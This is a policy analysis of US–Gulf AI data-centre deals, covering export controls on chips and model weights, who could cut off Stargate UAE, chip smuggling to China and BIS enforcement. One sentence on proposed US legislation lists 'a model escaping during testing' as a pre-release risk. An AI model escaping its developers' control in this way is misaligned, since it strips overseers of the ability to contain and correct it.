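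Voting matters because a landlord can earn a good income from a building without any influence over what the tenants do in it. The UAE decides which models its university trains, but no published term gives it a vote on OpenAI's models, including those that will run in Abu Dhabi. It comes closest to having a say in common rules through Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain initiative. It has proposed a system there to verify where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The proposal could influence how countries track chips, but it would not give anyone a vote on models.

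The UAE's position is weakest when Washington objects. The July 2026 rule greatly improved its access, but companies there still need American approval by name (National Law Review, 2026). Under the November 2026 rule, a country that tolerates evasion of the new limits on remote access may face import restrictions or a lower export status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The same rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, another participant in Pax Silica, though companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Participation evidently did not give Singapore the right to buy chips freely, and there is no reason to think it gives the UAE that right.

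Washington can also withhold models, whoever owns the data centre. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted them by the end of the month, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). A short interruption would be more serious for a government that had built its public services around one company's models, as Abu Dhabi hopes to do, than for an office that uses AI to write letters.

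A right is safer when its holder has a physical means of defending it. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centres and divide the encrypted model weights among the founders. If the United States tried to seize the project, the others could stop the machines. A Gulf state that joined later would have neither protection. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* suggests a less demanding safeguard, in which countries pool enough computing capacity to fall back on if a supplier cuts them off. This would allow them to leave the supplier, though they would still depend on it while they stayed.

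A campus can expand from 200 megawatts to 5 gigawatts while its owner's rights stay the same, so growth alone doesn't show a move toward shared ownership. Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent terms within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. The idea comes from Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose founding agreement led to a smaller American vote. The Gulf deals have no comparable deadline. The only fixed date for G42 is April 2027, when its approval expires.

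G42 could keep its access to chips by becoming majority American-owned. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling shares to American investors. Just Security adds that Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of it. G42's present owners might still gain from such a sale if they kept a large minority share in a faster-growing company, but the UAE would have given up control in return for income.

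Some American analysts also want an explicit ceiling on Gulf computing capacity. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends further partnership with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in computing. This aim is reasonable from Washington's point of view, and it would still allow much larger Gulf data centres. But if the Gulf states could gain rights only while they stayed behind the United States, they would not be moving towards equal ownership.

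The last test is whether others can join, which separates an institution from a favour. The July rule is more open than one might expect. According to the Federal Register, any company in the UAE can use the 30-day procedure that G42 would use to renew its approval. BIS judges each case on American security and foreign policy interests and on the applicant's record of compliance, so companies can't know in advance what will be enough. The path for countries is less clear. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the UAE's new status, but Washington has not published a list of conditions for granting it.

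Pax Silica has similar gaps. Thirty-five countries signed a statement on AI at its June 2026 summit, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*, but not all of them are members. Bahrain, for example, signed without being formally admitted, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact*. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, calls it a "coalition of capabilities" whose membership depends on each country's industries and companies. A country without minerals, money or chip factories could hardly qualify by promising to follow the rules. O'Keefe would open membership to most states that accept the commitments. Under Forethought's plan, rejecting a willing applicant would count as a major decision and need a supermajority.

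### When the new owners are autocracies

All of this assumes that wider ownership is desirable. Many people would disagree if the new owners were the rulers of the UAE and Saudi Arabia, whom their citizens can neither choose nor remove.

The Emirati and Saudi governments punish critics severely. In 2024 a court in Abu Dhabi gave 43 people life sentences in a mass trial of dissidents. In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison over her posts on Twitter. Later rulings cut the term, and she left prison in 2025. American intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs Humain, approved the 2018 operation to capture or kill the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. He denies ordering it.

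The UAE also has a record of digital surveillance. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the devices of activists and journalists. Later that year, the New York Times reported that the Emirati government used ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. One of the app's creators denied this. The Associated Press found that ToTok's only registered shareholder was G42.

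Better AI would make mass surveillance much cheaper, and it would not take many chips. If a government recorded ten minutes of telephone calls a day from each of 11 million residents, it would collect as much speech as about 76,000 people talking around the clock. If one H100 can transcribe speech a hundred times faster than people talk, fewer than 800 could transcribe it all. Perhaps a hundred more could run a language model the size of K2 Horizon to read the transcripts. The total is about 1 per cent of what Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025. Smaller chip sales would therefore do little to prevent mass surveillance, although they could limit more ambitious military and intelligence uses.

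The war in Sudan strengthens the objection in the UAE's case. The Sudanese army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been at war since April 2023. In January 2024 a United Nations panel of experts said allegations that the UAE was sending weapons to the RSF through Chad were credible. A year later the US government determined that the RSF had committed genocide and imposed sanctions on seven companies in the UAE linked to the force. The UAE denies arming the RSF. Sudan brought a case against the UAE at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed it in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts. The RSF captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians there. Commerce approved G42's chips less than four weeks later.

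Defenders of wider ownership can reply that leaving advanced AI with one state also concentrates power, and that democracies can decline. MacAskill wants no single country to control superintelligence because that country might become a dictatorship or impose one on the world. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* adds that a government can restrain a private company that grows too powerful, but there is no equivalent check on a government that builds AGI itself, though other states might restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. The essay concedes that outsiders would find a group of governments harder to restrain, because the group would be stronger than any single member.

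This reply supports sharing power, but not necessarily with autocrats. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because he thinks their leaders are much less likely to want authoritarian rule and would insist on checks to protect themselves from one another. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should join, because AI poses risks to countries with different political systems and an agreement without China might fail if China could make its own advanced chips.

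A Gulf vote would restrain Washington only if the Gulf government casting it were free to disagree. A government that needs American permission for 83,000 replacement chips a year would struggle to oppose an American president. The two sides might also have private reasons to agree. According to Phenomenal World, shortly before Trump's inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, bought 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company led by the Trump and Witkoff families for $500 million. The client model thus weakens the best argument for giving the Gulf a vote.

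Keeping control in Washington does not reliably protect people in the Gulf either. The published summaries of the deals list conditions on security and investment but none on human rights. According to the Federal Register, the United States also chose in its July rule to give Emirati government agencies easier access to goods it restricts for "crime control". That category includes police equipment, and BIS normally considers a government's human rights record before it licenses such goods.

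Ownership could instead be granted in parts. A Gulf fund could receive profits from a joint project without votes, as companies would under Forethought's plan, or a government could have reserved computing capacity for hospitals and universities but not for its police. Somebody would have to enforce such limits, most obviously the United States through its power to cut off chips, but a part-owner would want to escape that power. A joint institution could enforce the limits instead by suspending members that broke its rules, but its members would first have to agree that repression was grounds for suspension. MacAskill's draft includes a promise not to use AI to persecute people at home, yet an outside country's good standing depends only on whether it has trained forbidden models or attacked members, so arming a militia in Sudan would not count unless Sudan had joined.

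## Who controls the chips, the buildings and the models

Once Stargate UAE opens, ChatGPT may answer a user in Dubai from a data centre that G42 built, using chips that G42 probably owns and electricity from an Emirati state company. Oracle and OpenAI will operate the machines, and the model will be OpenAI's. Several organisations under two legal systems will each be able to stop the service, some within minutes and others only over years.

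The table separates the capacity that American companies run in the UAE from G42's own and Humain's.

| Layer | Run by US companies in the UAE | G42's own | Humain's | Whose law applies | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Emirati state | Emirati state | Saudi state | Host's | Host |
| Building | G42 owns; US companies lease | G42 owns and runs | Humain owns and runs, or leases out | Host's | Host, or G42 as landlord |
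| Chips | G42 probably owns those at Stargate UAE; Microsoft owns its own | G42 owns and runs | Humain owns most | Host's property law and US export law | Washington for new chips; host for installed ones |
| Cloud software | Oracle, Microsoft and others | Core42, partly on Microsoft's software | Humain and its mostly American suppliers | US law for American suppliers; host's law for local service | Supplier or Washington |
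| Model weights | OpenAI and other developers | American developers; G42 for its own models | American developers; Humain for ALLaM | US law for American models | Developer or Washington; nobody for downloaded open models |
| Choice of users | Operator, within US and Emirati rules | G42, within the same rules | Humain, within its licence and Saudi rules | Both | Operator, Washington or host |

### Land, power and buildings

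The host has nearly complete control of the land and electricity. One state company, Emirates Water and Electricity Company, buys the power for Abu Dhabi's grid. At full size, the AI campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A customer that large cannot easily switch supplier. If the government cut power in August, when air conditioning strains the grid, it could also describe the cut as ordinary grid management.

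In Saudi Arabia the state is lender, borrower and electricity supplier. Its infrastructure fund is lending Humain the money for substations and power lines, and the Public Investment Fund controls both Humain and the national electricity company. The state oil company, Aramco, has a 49 per cent stake in Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies. The company also argues that whoever controls a grid connection can set terms for everyone who depends on it.

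Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* reports that Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is developing the first fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus. Khazna is also building Microsoft's 200-megawatt expansion, so OpenAI and Microsoft will have the same Emirati landlord. The companies have not published their leases. Disputes under contracts like these often go to arbitration or to the courts of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, which apply English common law. An American tenant would probably trust either more than an ordinary Emirati court, but a favourable ruling would help little if the government wanted the tenant out.

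Humain builds for its own use and for tenants. Its first customer at Neom, the new city Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea, is Nebius, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, will depend on Saudi electricity and American export rules.

### Chips

Even as their owner, G42 could not do whatever it liked with the chips at Stargate UAE, because American export law still applies to them after delivery. G42's approval under the July 2026 rule also covers only computing equipment. The eight American companies and the Emirati ministries may use a wider exemption that includes security equipment for data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras, according to the Federal Register.

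The Gulf also depends on Nvidia as a company. When reports about its chief executive threw Nvidia into crisis in November 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) described the Emirati and Saudi plans as a huge bet on that one supplier.

### Cloud software and model weights

Cloud software divides the machines among customers, checks who they are and bills them. Oracle supplies it at Stargate UAE, and Microsoft supplies it in its own data centres. G42's cloud company, Core42, sells the Abu Dhabi government a "sovereign" cloud built on Microsoft's Azure. A ministry could therefore keep its files on G42's service, under Emirati law, and still need Microsoft to maintain the underlying software.

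OpenAI keeps its model weights when it serves customers from data centers in Abu Dhabi, and the customers receive only the models' output. G42 and Humain have full control only of models they can copy, such as Jais, ALLaM, K2 and Chinese open-weight models.

American export law treats using a program differently from possessing it. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they cannot download it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the November 2026 rule narrows this position without overturning it. The general control on model weights is gone, so OpenAI no longer has to consider it when copying a model to Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department could still restrict a particular model, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

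### The choice of users

The operator of a service has the first say over who may use it, and can refuse a government without an order from Washington. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. An Emirati ministry that rents computing from Microsoft accepts the same kind of terms. If the ministry used G42's own chips and an open model, no American company could enforce such terms, although Washington could still act through export law.

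Washington has recently gained more say over customers. In May 2025 the two governments promised to work together on stronger customer checks at the campus, according to the US Department of Commerce. BIS (2026) then presented its November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries.

Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked data centres, because BIS adds their capacity together.

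Morrison Foerster explains that the control also applies when a chip's use changes after delivery, even if its current holder had no part in the original sale. If G42 sold chips to another Emirati company that then rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm, the control could apply to the transfer. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future deliveries because the US government has no practical way to switch off machines in a foreign data centre.

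In Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, warns that the UAE will become "the first real competitor" to the United States and its hyperscalers. That could become true of G42's own cloud, but it fits Stargate UAE less well, because an American company will be the main user there and will serve American models.

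### What Washington can withhold

The easiest step for the US government is to refuse new licences. Humain faces that risk with every purchase. G42 will face it from April 2027 unless it keeps its approval, and Microsoft or OpenAI would face it only if BIS changed its rule. The Middle East Institute believes the approvals will keep the Gulf tied to American technology as its computing capacity grows to gigawatts. A refusal hurts within a year if the buyer wants to expand, but a buyer content with the chips it has could wait much longer.

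Washington can also pressure the owners of chips that have already arrived. American export regulations forbid anyone to sell, finance, service or use an item they know was involved in a violation. If G42 broke a condition of its approval, Nvidia could not repair the chips, a bank could not safely lend against them, and an American tenant could not run its models on them. G42's engineers could still keep the machines running, but they would be breaking American law, and the company could lose its remaining suppliers.

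Export licensing covers advanced chips and the software and technical information for them, so the US government can stop updates and technical support. Disabling the chips themselves would be harder. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch or back door, and the basic software for running AI on them does not need the company's permission each time it starts. If updates stopped, G42 would gradually lose security fixes and support for new kinds of models.

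An order to an American operator works much faster. Under a 1977 emergency powers law, the president can forbid Americans to do business with a foreign person, company or government. Such an order would force Oracle to withdraw its staff from Stargate UAE and Microsoft to close accounts, whoever owned the buildings. Microsoft's treatment of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, gives some idea of the speed. In July 2025 it suspended Nayara's email and other services after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Neither India nor the United States had imposed the sanctions. A company with staff and customers in a country has reasons to listen to its courts, but Microsoft could hardly have backed down so quickly if Washington had ordered the suspension.

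G42 may soon be subject to such orders. It must become a "U.S. company" to keep its approval without reapplying, but the July rule does not define that term. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean a company headquartered in the United States. On that reading, G42 could qualify by moving its head office there, and Sheikh Tahnoon could keep control of the shares. But G42, which owns the data halls and the chips, would then have to obey American sanctions law everywhere, and Washington would gain power over the two layers where it now has the least.

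### American access to data in the Gulf

American courts can order an American company to hand over data that it stores abroad. Congress settled this in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after Microsoft had refused to give prosecutors emails from a server in Ireland. The act applies to any data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control". Prosecutors need a warrant or another legal order, but not the consent of the country where the server is.

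At the launch of Stargate UAE, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that the project "sets a new standard for digital sovereignty", according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025). Keeping data in Abu Dhabi makes it easier for Emirati courts to reach, but American courts can still reach it if Oracle can open the files. A Microsoft executive was more cautious in June 2025, when he told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without French consent.

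The CLOUD Act lets a company ask a court to cancel or change an American order that would force it to break a foreign country's law, but only if that country has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. There is no sign that the UAE or Saudi Arabia has one. A company there could still ask an American judge to weigh the conflict between the two countries' laws, but the result would be less certain.

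An American court would find it harder to obtain Humain's data when Humain stores it on its own servers and runs ALLaM. The court would need jurisdiction over Humain itself, which is possible if the company does enough business in the United States, and Saudi Arabia might tell Humain to refuse. Data on Core42's cloud falls between these cases, because the court's access depends on whether Microsoft can read the data. Customers can encrypt stored files and keep the keys, which protects an archive well. But an AI model normally has to work on readable text, so the operator can see the text unless it uses special hardware that shields it during processing.

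### What the host can do

The UAE could take over Stargate UAE within hours, since it has police nearby and OpenAI has no force of its own there. If G42 already owns the hall and the chips, the government would only be seizing Emirati property from an American tenant, though it might also capture a copy of OpenAI's model, depending on how well the company had protected it. Seizing Microsoft's data centres would give the UAE chips it did not already own. In either case, Washington would stop further deliveries, and other foreign investors would reconsider whether their own property was safe.

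Cutting the power is easier to reverse. OpenAI would lose customers during an outage of a few days, but nothing would be destroyed, and the two sides could still settle the dispute. The harm to OpenAI would depend on its spare capacity at other sites. If it had enough in Texas, it could move the work there, though users in the Gulf would get slower answers.

Gulf governments have already used local law to change the behaviour of a foreign technology company. In August 2010 the UAE's telecoms regulator said it would suspend BlackBerry's email and messaging from 11 October because the authorities could not monitor the encrypted traffic. Three days before the deadline, the regulator said the services now complied with Emirati rules. Neither side disclosed what BlackBerry had changed. The company made the phones and controlled the software, but it needed the regulator's permission to operate.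 A cloud company also needs permits, and it has local staff whom the authorities can question or arrest.

Withholding investment is a slower way for the Gulf states to apply pressure. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed agreements on energy, investment and public services in Abu Dhabi in the autumn of 2026, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The UAE could also delay the investment in American Stargate sites that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes. Refusing to invest would matter most when other investors were nervous about AI, but the Gulf funds would lose a share of any later profits.

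### A complete cut-off

A worked example shows how these powers play out over time. Suppose that Stargate UAE is complete in early 2028, with the 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI project, and that Washington then ends all licences and support after a dispute. The example also rests on these assumptions:

- G42 owns the chips, and nobody damages the site.
- Washington forbids American companies to operate anything in the UAE and allows no period for winding down.
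- Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands follow the American rules, and China has no large surplus of chips to sell.
- Up to 9 per cent of the chips fail each year.
- The world's AI computing power, about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, doubles every year.

The failure rate comes from Meta, which trained a large model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Faults in the processors and their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost 9 per cent of those chips in a year at that rate. Many faulty chips work again after a restart or repair, so 9 per cent is pessimistic.

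On the first day, OpenAI's and Oracle's staff stop work. OpenAI deletes its weights from the site or withdraws the keys that unlock them, and everyone in the UAE who relies on ChatGPT or Microsoft's cloud loses access. Ministries with no copies of their records elsewhere are in serious trouble. Shipments stop, including those already paid for. G42 still has a hall full of working machines, with electricity and cooling.

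Its engineers could probably have part of the site running again within a few weeks by installing free software for managing the machines and loading K2 or a Chinese open model. The service would be worse than before, and the American staff who knew the site best would have gone.

The shortage of parts would become noticeable over the following months. G42 can buy pumps, cables and power supplies from many countries, but not new Nvidia processors or the special switches that connect them, so it would strip broken racks to repair others. Russian airlines have kept most of their Western aircraft flying with cannibalised and smuggled parts since Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying them in 2022. G42 would also have to isolate its machines more carefully from the internet, because Nvidia would no longer send it security fixes.

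After five years at the pessimistic rate, 62 per cent of the chips still work:

- 2 million × 0.91⁵ ≈ 1.25 million H100-equivalents

By then the site would be almost irrelevant to competition at the frontier, because its share of the world's AI computing power would have fallen from about 1.6 per cent to 0.03 per cent. Newer chips would do far more work per unit of electricity, so foreign customers would have little reason to rent the old ones, and the UAE's plan to export computing would have failed.

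The site would still be very useful at home. A model like the largest K2 Horizon needs about 47 billion operations for each token it produces. If the surviving chips ran at a tenth of their top speed, to allow for the inefficiency of answering many people at once:

- 1.25 million × 990 trillion × 0.1 ÷ 47 billion ≈ 2.6 billion tokens per second

That is more than 200 tokens a second for each of the UAE's 11 million residents, day and night. The country could translate documents, tutor every schoolchild and run its government offices with AI, using models as good as those anyone could download for free. It could also train successors to those models, though they would not match the newest American ones. The halls, substations and power plants would also remain, and they would be worth more if China had chips to spare by 2033.

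Humain would have much less computing capacity if it were cut off with only the 35,000 chips that Commerce approved in November 2025. After five years at the same failure rate, those chips could produce about three tokens a second for each person in Saudi Arabia, enough for occasional questions but not for software agents working all day. If Microsoft owned the host's capacity, the UAE would have to seize the chips before Microsoft's staff could wipe or disable the systems.

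A host that owns its chips and has already received a large number of them is more independent than the client model suggests. American control is strongest over a government that wants to stay at the frontier of AI or earn money from foreign customers, and weaker over one that mainly wants to serve or monitor its own population. Both Gulf governments want to stay at the frontier and sell to foreign customers.

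### Whether frontier models are trained in the Gulf

No developer is known to have trained a frontier model in the Gulf by December 2026. Microsoft uses its Emirati data centres to run finished models for customers, and no hall at Stargate UAE was confirmed to be working. Gulf developers have also trained some of their own models abroad. G42 and its partners, for example, trained the first Jais on a Cerebras supercomputer in California.

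The founders of Stargate UAE mostly describe it as a place to run models. Their joint announcement promises "low latency inferencing", which means quick answers from a finished model. G42 used nearly the same words when it welcomed its chip licence in November 2025, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Being near users helps the site deliver quick answers, but it matters less for training, when no user is waiting for a response. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* predicts that the full campus will be used for both, and no published term forbids training there.

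The site will be large enough for it. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The first 200 megawatts should provide 253,000 H100-equivalents, on Epoch AI's estimate. At 40 per cent of top speed:

- 253,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁰ operations per second
- 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

Outsiders might not notice if a data center switched from running models to training them. Developers now improve their models partly by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is much like answering customers' queries, and a company can do it far from the site where it updates the weights. OpenAI could therefore use spare capacity in Abu Dhabi at night for a model it was officially training in Texas.

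Members of Congress put forward three main proposals on frontier AI in late 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by 5 December. How far each would apply abroad depends on the activity it regulates, because American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

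The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would therefore apply to a model OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi once OpenAI wanted to offer it to Americans. It would do less about risks that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or a model escaping during testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could question OpenAI's staff in San Francisco about a training run in Abu Dhabi, but they would need Emirati permission to inspect the data center there. The government would have a stronger legal basis for halting the run if the law expressly covered foreign sites.

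An American company could not escape regulation just by training abroad, because its executives, money and most of its research staff would still be in the United States. An Emirati developer that trained in Abu Dhabi and sold nothing to Americans would be much harder to reach. Washington could threaten to cut off its supply of chips, but the developer would already have the chips for that run.

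## Whether the security conditions work

The United States attached security conditions to its Gulf chip sales because of three dangers. Someone could ship the chips on to China, a Chinese company could rent them over the internet while they stayed in Abu Dhabi, or an insider or a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of an American model running there. Large campuses make smuggling fairly easy to detect, but they give much less protection against remote rental and theft of model weights.

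### What is public and what is secret

Neither government has published the security terms that came with the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain. American law generally keeps the contents of export licences confidential. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the Commerce Department to publish the requirements so that other buyers would know what to expect.

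G42 has disclosed more than either government. It runs its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed with guidance from Washington and Abu Dhabi. The company says the environment includes physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and the separation of regulated chips from other systems. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the State Department described the environment as "already operational". According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, the company says its controls exceed the licence conditions, but outsiders cannot check this claim without seeing the licence.

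The July 2026 rule, which let G42 and other listed parties import chips without a licence, is public but requires much less. The final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, though the purchaser and any middleman need not be. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to check the whole chain and keep records. The rule does not require guards, staff screening, audits of the data centre or reports on its customers.

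Just Security concludes that G42 can now import chips without the conditions on its earlier shipments. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's cloud company Core42, calls such commentary "inaccurate" and argues that the change will strengthen security. G42 has a reason to keep its controls, because BIS will consider its compliance record if it has to apply again in April 2027. But for new shipments, those controls now look more like a company's promise than a licence requirement. G42's framework also covers only its own infrastructure, and the Emirati armed forces can import chips without a licence too.

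Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their rules on sensitive goods. Officials had argued over licences for G42, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the rule ended that debate inside the administration.

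### Chips shipped on to China

A smuggler usually needs a company outside China that can place a plausible order. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others with running a scheme that relied on one. The three allegedly sold servers to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia that was a front for Chinese buyers. A logistics firm there repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

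The front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million worth went to China during three weeks in spring 2025. If each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, more than Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

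Estimates of how many chips are smuggled to China vary widely because most successful smuggling goes undetected. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The low end of that range is based on indictments and investigative reporting. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power and nearly four times what the 70,000 chips approved for G42 and Humain would provide.

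Most of the detailed evidence points to Southeast Asia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics can differ for legitimate reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, but those reasons can't easily explain a gap this large.

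There appears to be no public estimate of how many chips came through the Gulf. A source told Reuters in January 2025 that organised smuggling had been traced to the UAE as well as to Malaysia and Singapore, but gave no quantity. The Gulf's fairly clean record is also weak evidence about the new campuses, because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, when Humain had only just received its first Blackwell chips and G42 had not yet announced any.

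### Counting chips on a large campus

Supporters of the deals argue that an inspector can watch one huge campus more easily than hundreds of small buyers. A rack of 72 GB300s weighs well over a tonne and needs special power and cooling, so an operator cannot easily remove many racks unnoticed.

Sampling makes the inspector's job easier still. Suppose that 1 per cent of G42's 35,000 approved chips, or 350, had disappeared. An inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing:

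- 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If 350 companies had 100 chips each, an inspector might have to visit most of them to be as confident that none had sold all its chips. The supporters are therefore largely right about smuggling.

But they are right only if the inspector checks real chips. Fortune reports that the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly set up thousands of replica servers in a warehouse to fool government auditors. An inspector can detect replicas by choosing machines without notice and making them perform a calculation that only the right chip could finish in time.

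Location verification would allow some of these checks from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. The westernmost cities of China are about 2,600 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Abu Dhabi.

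Timing a chip's replies to a server can show that the chip is still in the region, but a radius of 200 kilometres also includes Dubai. More servers can narrow the area, although ordinary network delays make the result less precise. A chip that stops answering may be on its way to China or may simply be switched off. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also answer from a different machine. Even a perfect system would not identify the person using the chip.

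By December 2026 technology for checking the location of chips existed, but American law did not require its use. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software that could help operators check where their chips were. In February 2026 G42 announced plans for a "common operating picture", a system that would show American officials where G42's chips are and whether their use is authorised. Jacob Helberg of the State Department described it to The National (2026) as a voluntary pilot that could provide "total transparency". In April the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still exploring the system, and there is no public sign that it has started operating since. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress, would make some form of checking compulsory.

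### How many inspectors there are

BIS has few people to do this work. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress in July that its enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad. He asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad because current resources were "spread too thin". The inspection record supports him, though an agency head asking for money has reason to stress a shortage. BIS officers made just over 1,400 checks on foreign buyers in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026). That averages about 23 per country, across every kind of controlled product.

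Checks are easier in the UAE than in most countries because BIS keeps an export control officer there. Inspecting a few campuses is also manageable, whereas visiting 350 small buyers would use up a quarter of BIS's annual checks. More money would help, but the GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for deciding how many staff it needs.

BIS has become stricter with American sellers. Kessler testified that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A fine of that size deters a company with assets in the United States more than it deters a front company that can disappear after one large order.

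Enforcement also depends on Washington's wider policy towards China. According to Legis1 (2026), members of both parties complained at the same July hearing that BIS had added no one to its main trade blacklist for eight months, which critics took as a concession to Beijing. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, also questioned Kessler about guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

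### Renting the chips from China

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by registering a subsidiary in a third country and signing an ordinary cloud contract. It uploads its data, trains a model and downloads the finished weights. Because the chips never move, an inspector could not detect this by counting them. The Council on Foreign Relations cites ample evidence that Chinese firms have used shell companies to reach American chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia. In Il Foglio, the former White House official Chris McGuire calls the UAE "a back door for China".

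The main defence is for operators to check who owns a new client, who pays its bills and where its staff connect from. This is hard because a shell company in Singapore or Dubai can have a local director, a local bank account and a real office.

The July rule's condition that every end user must have approval would not usually cover a company that only rents time on a chip. Under export law an end user is normally someone who receives the chips themselves, and BIS has long held that remote computing is not an export. Just Security points out that the limits on Chinese remote access had come from the individual licences, so the July rule removed them for listed parties.

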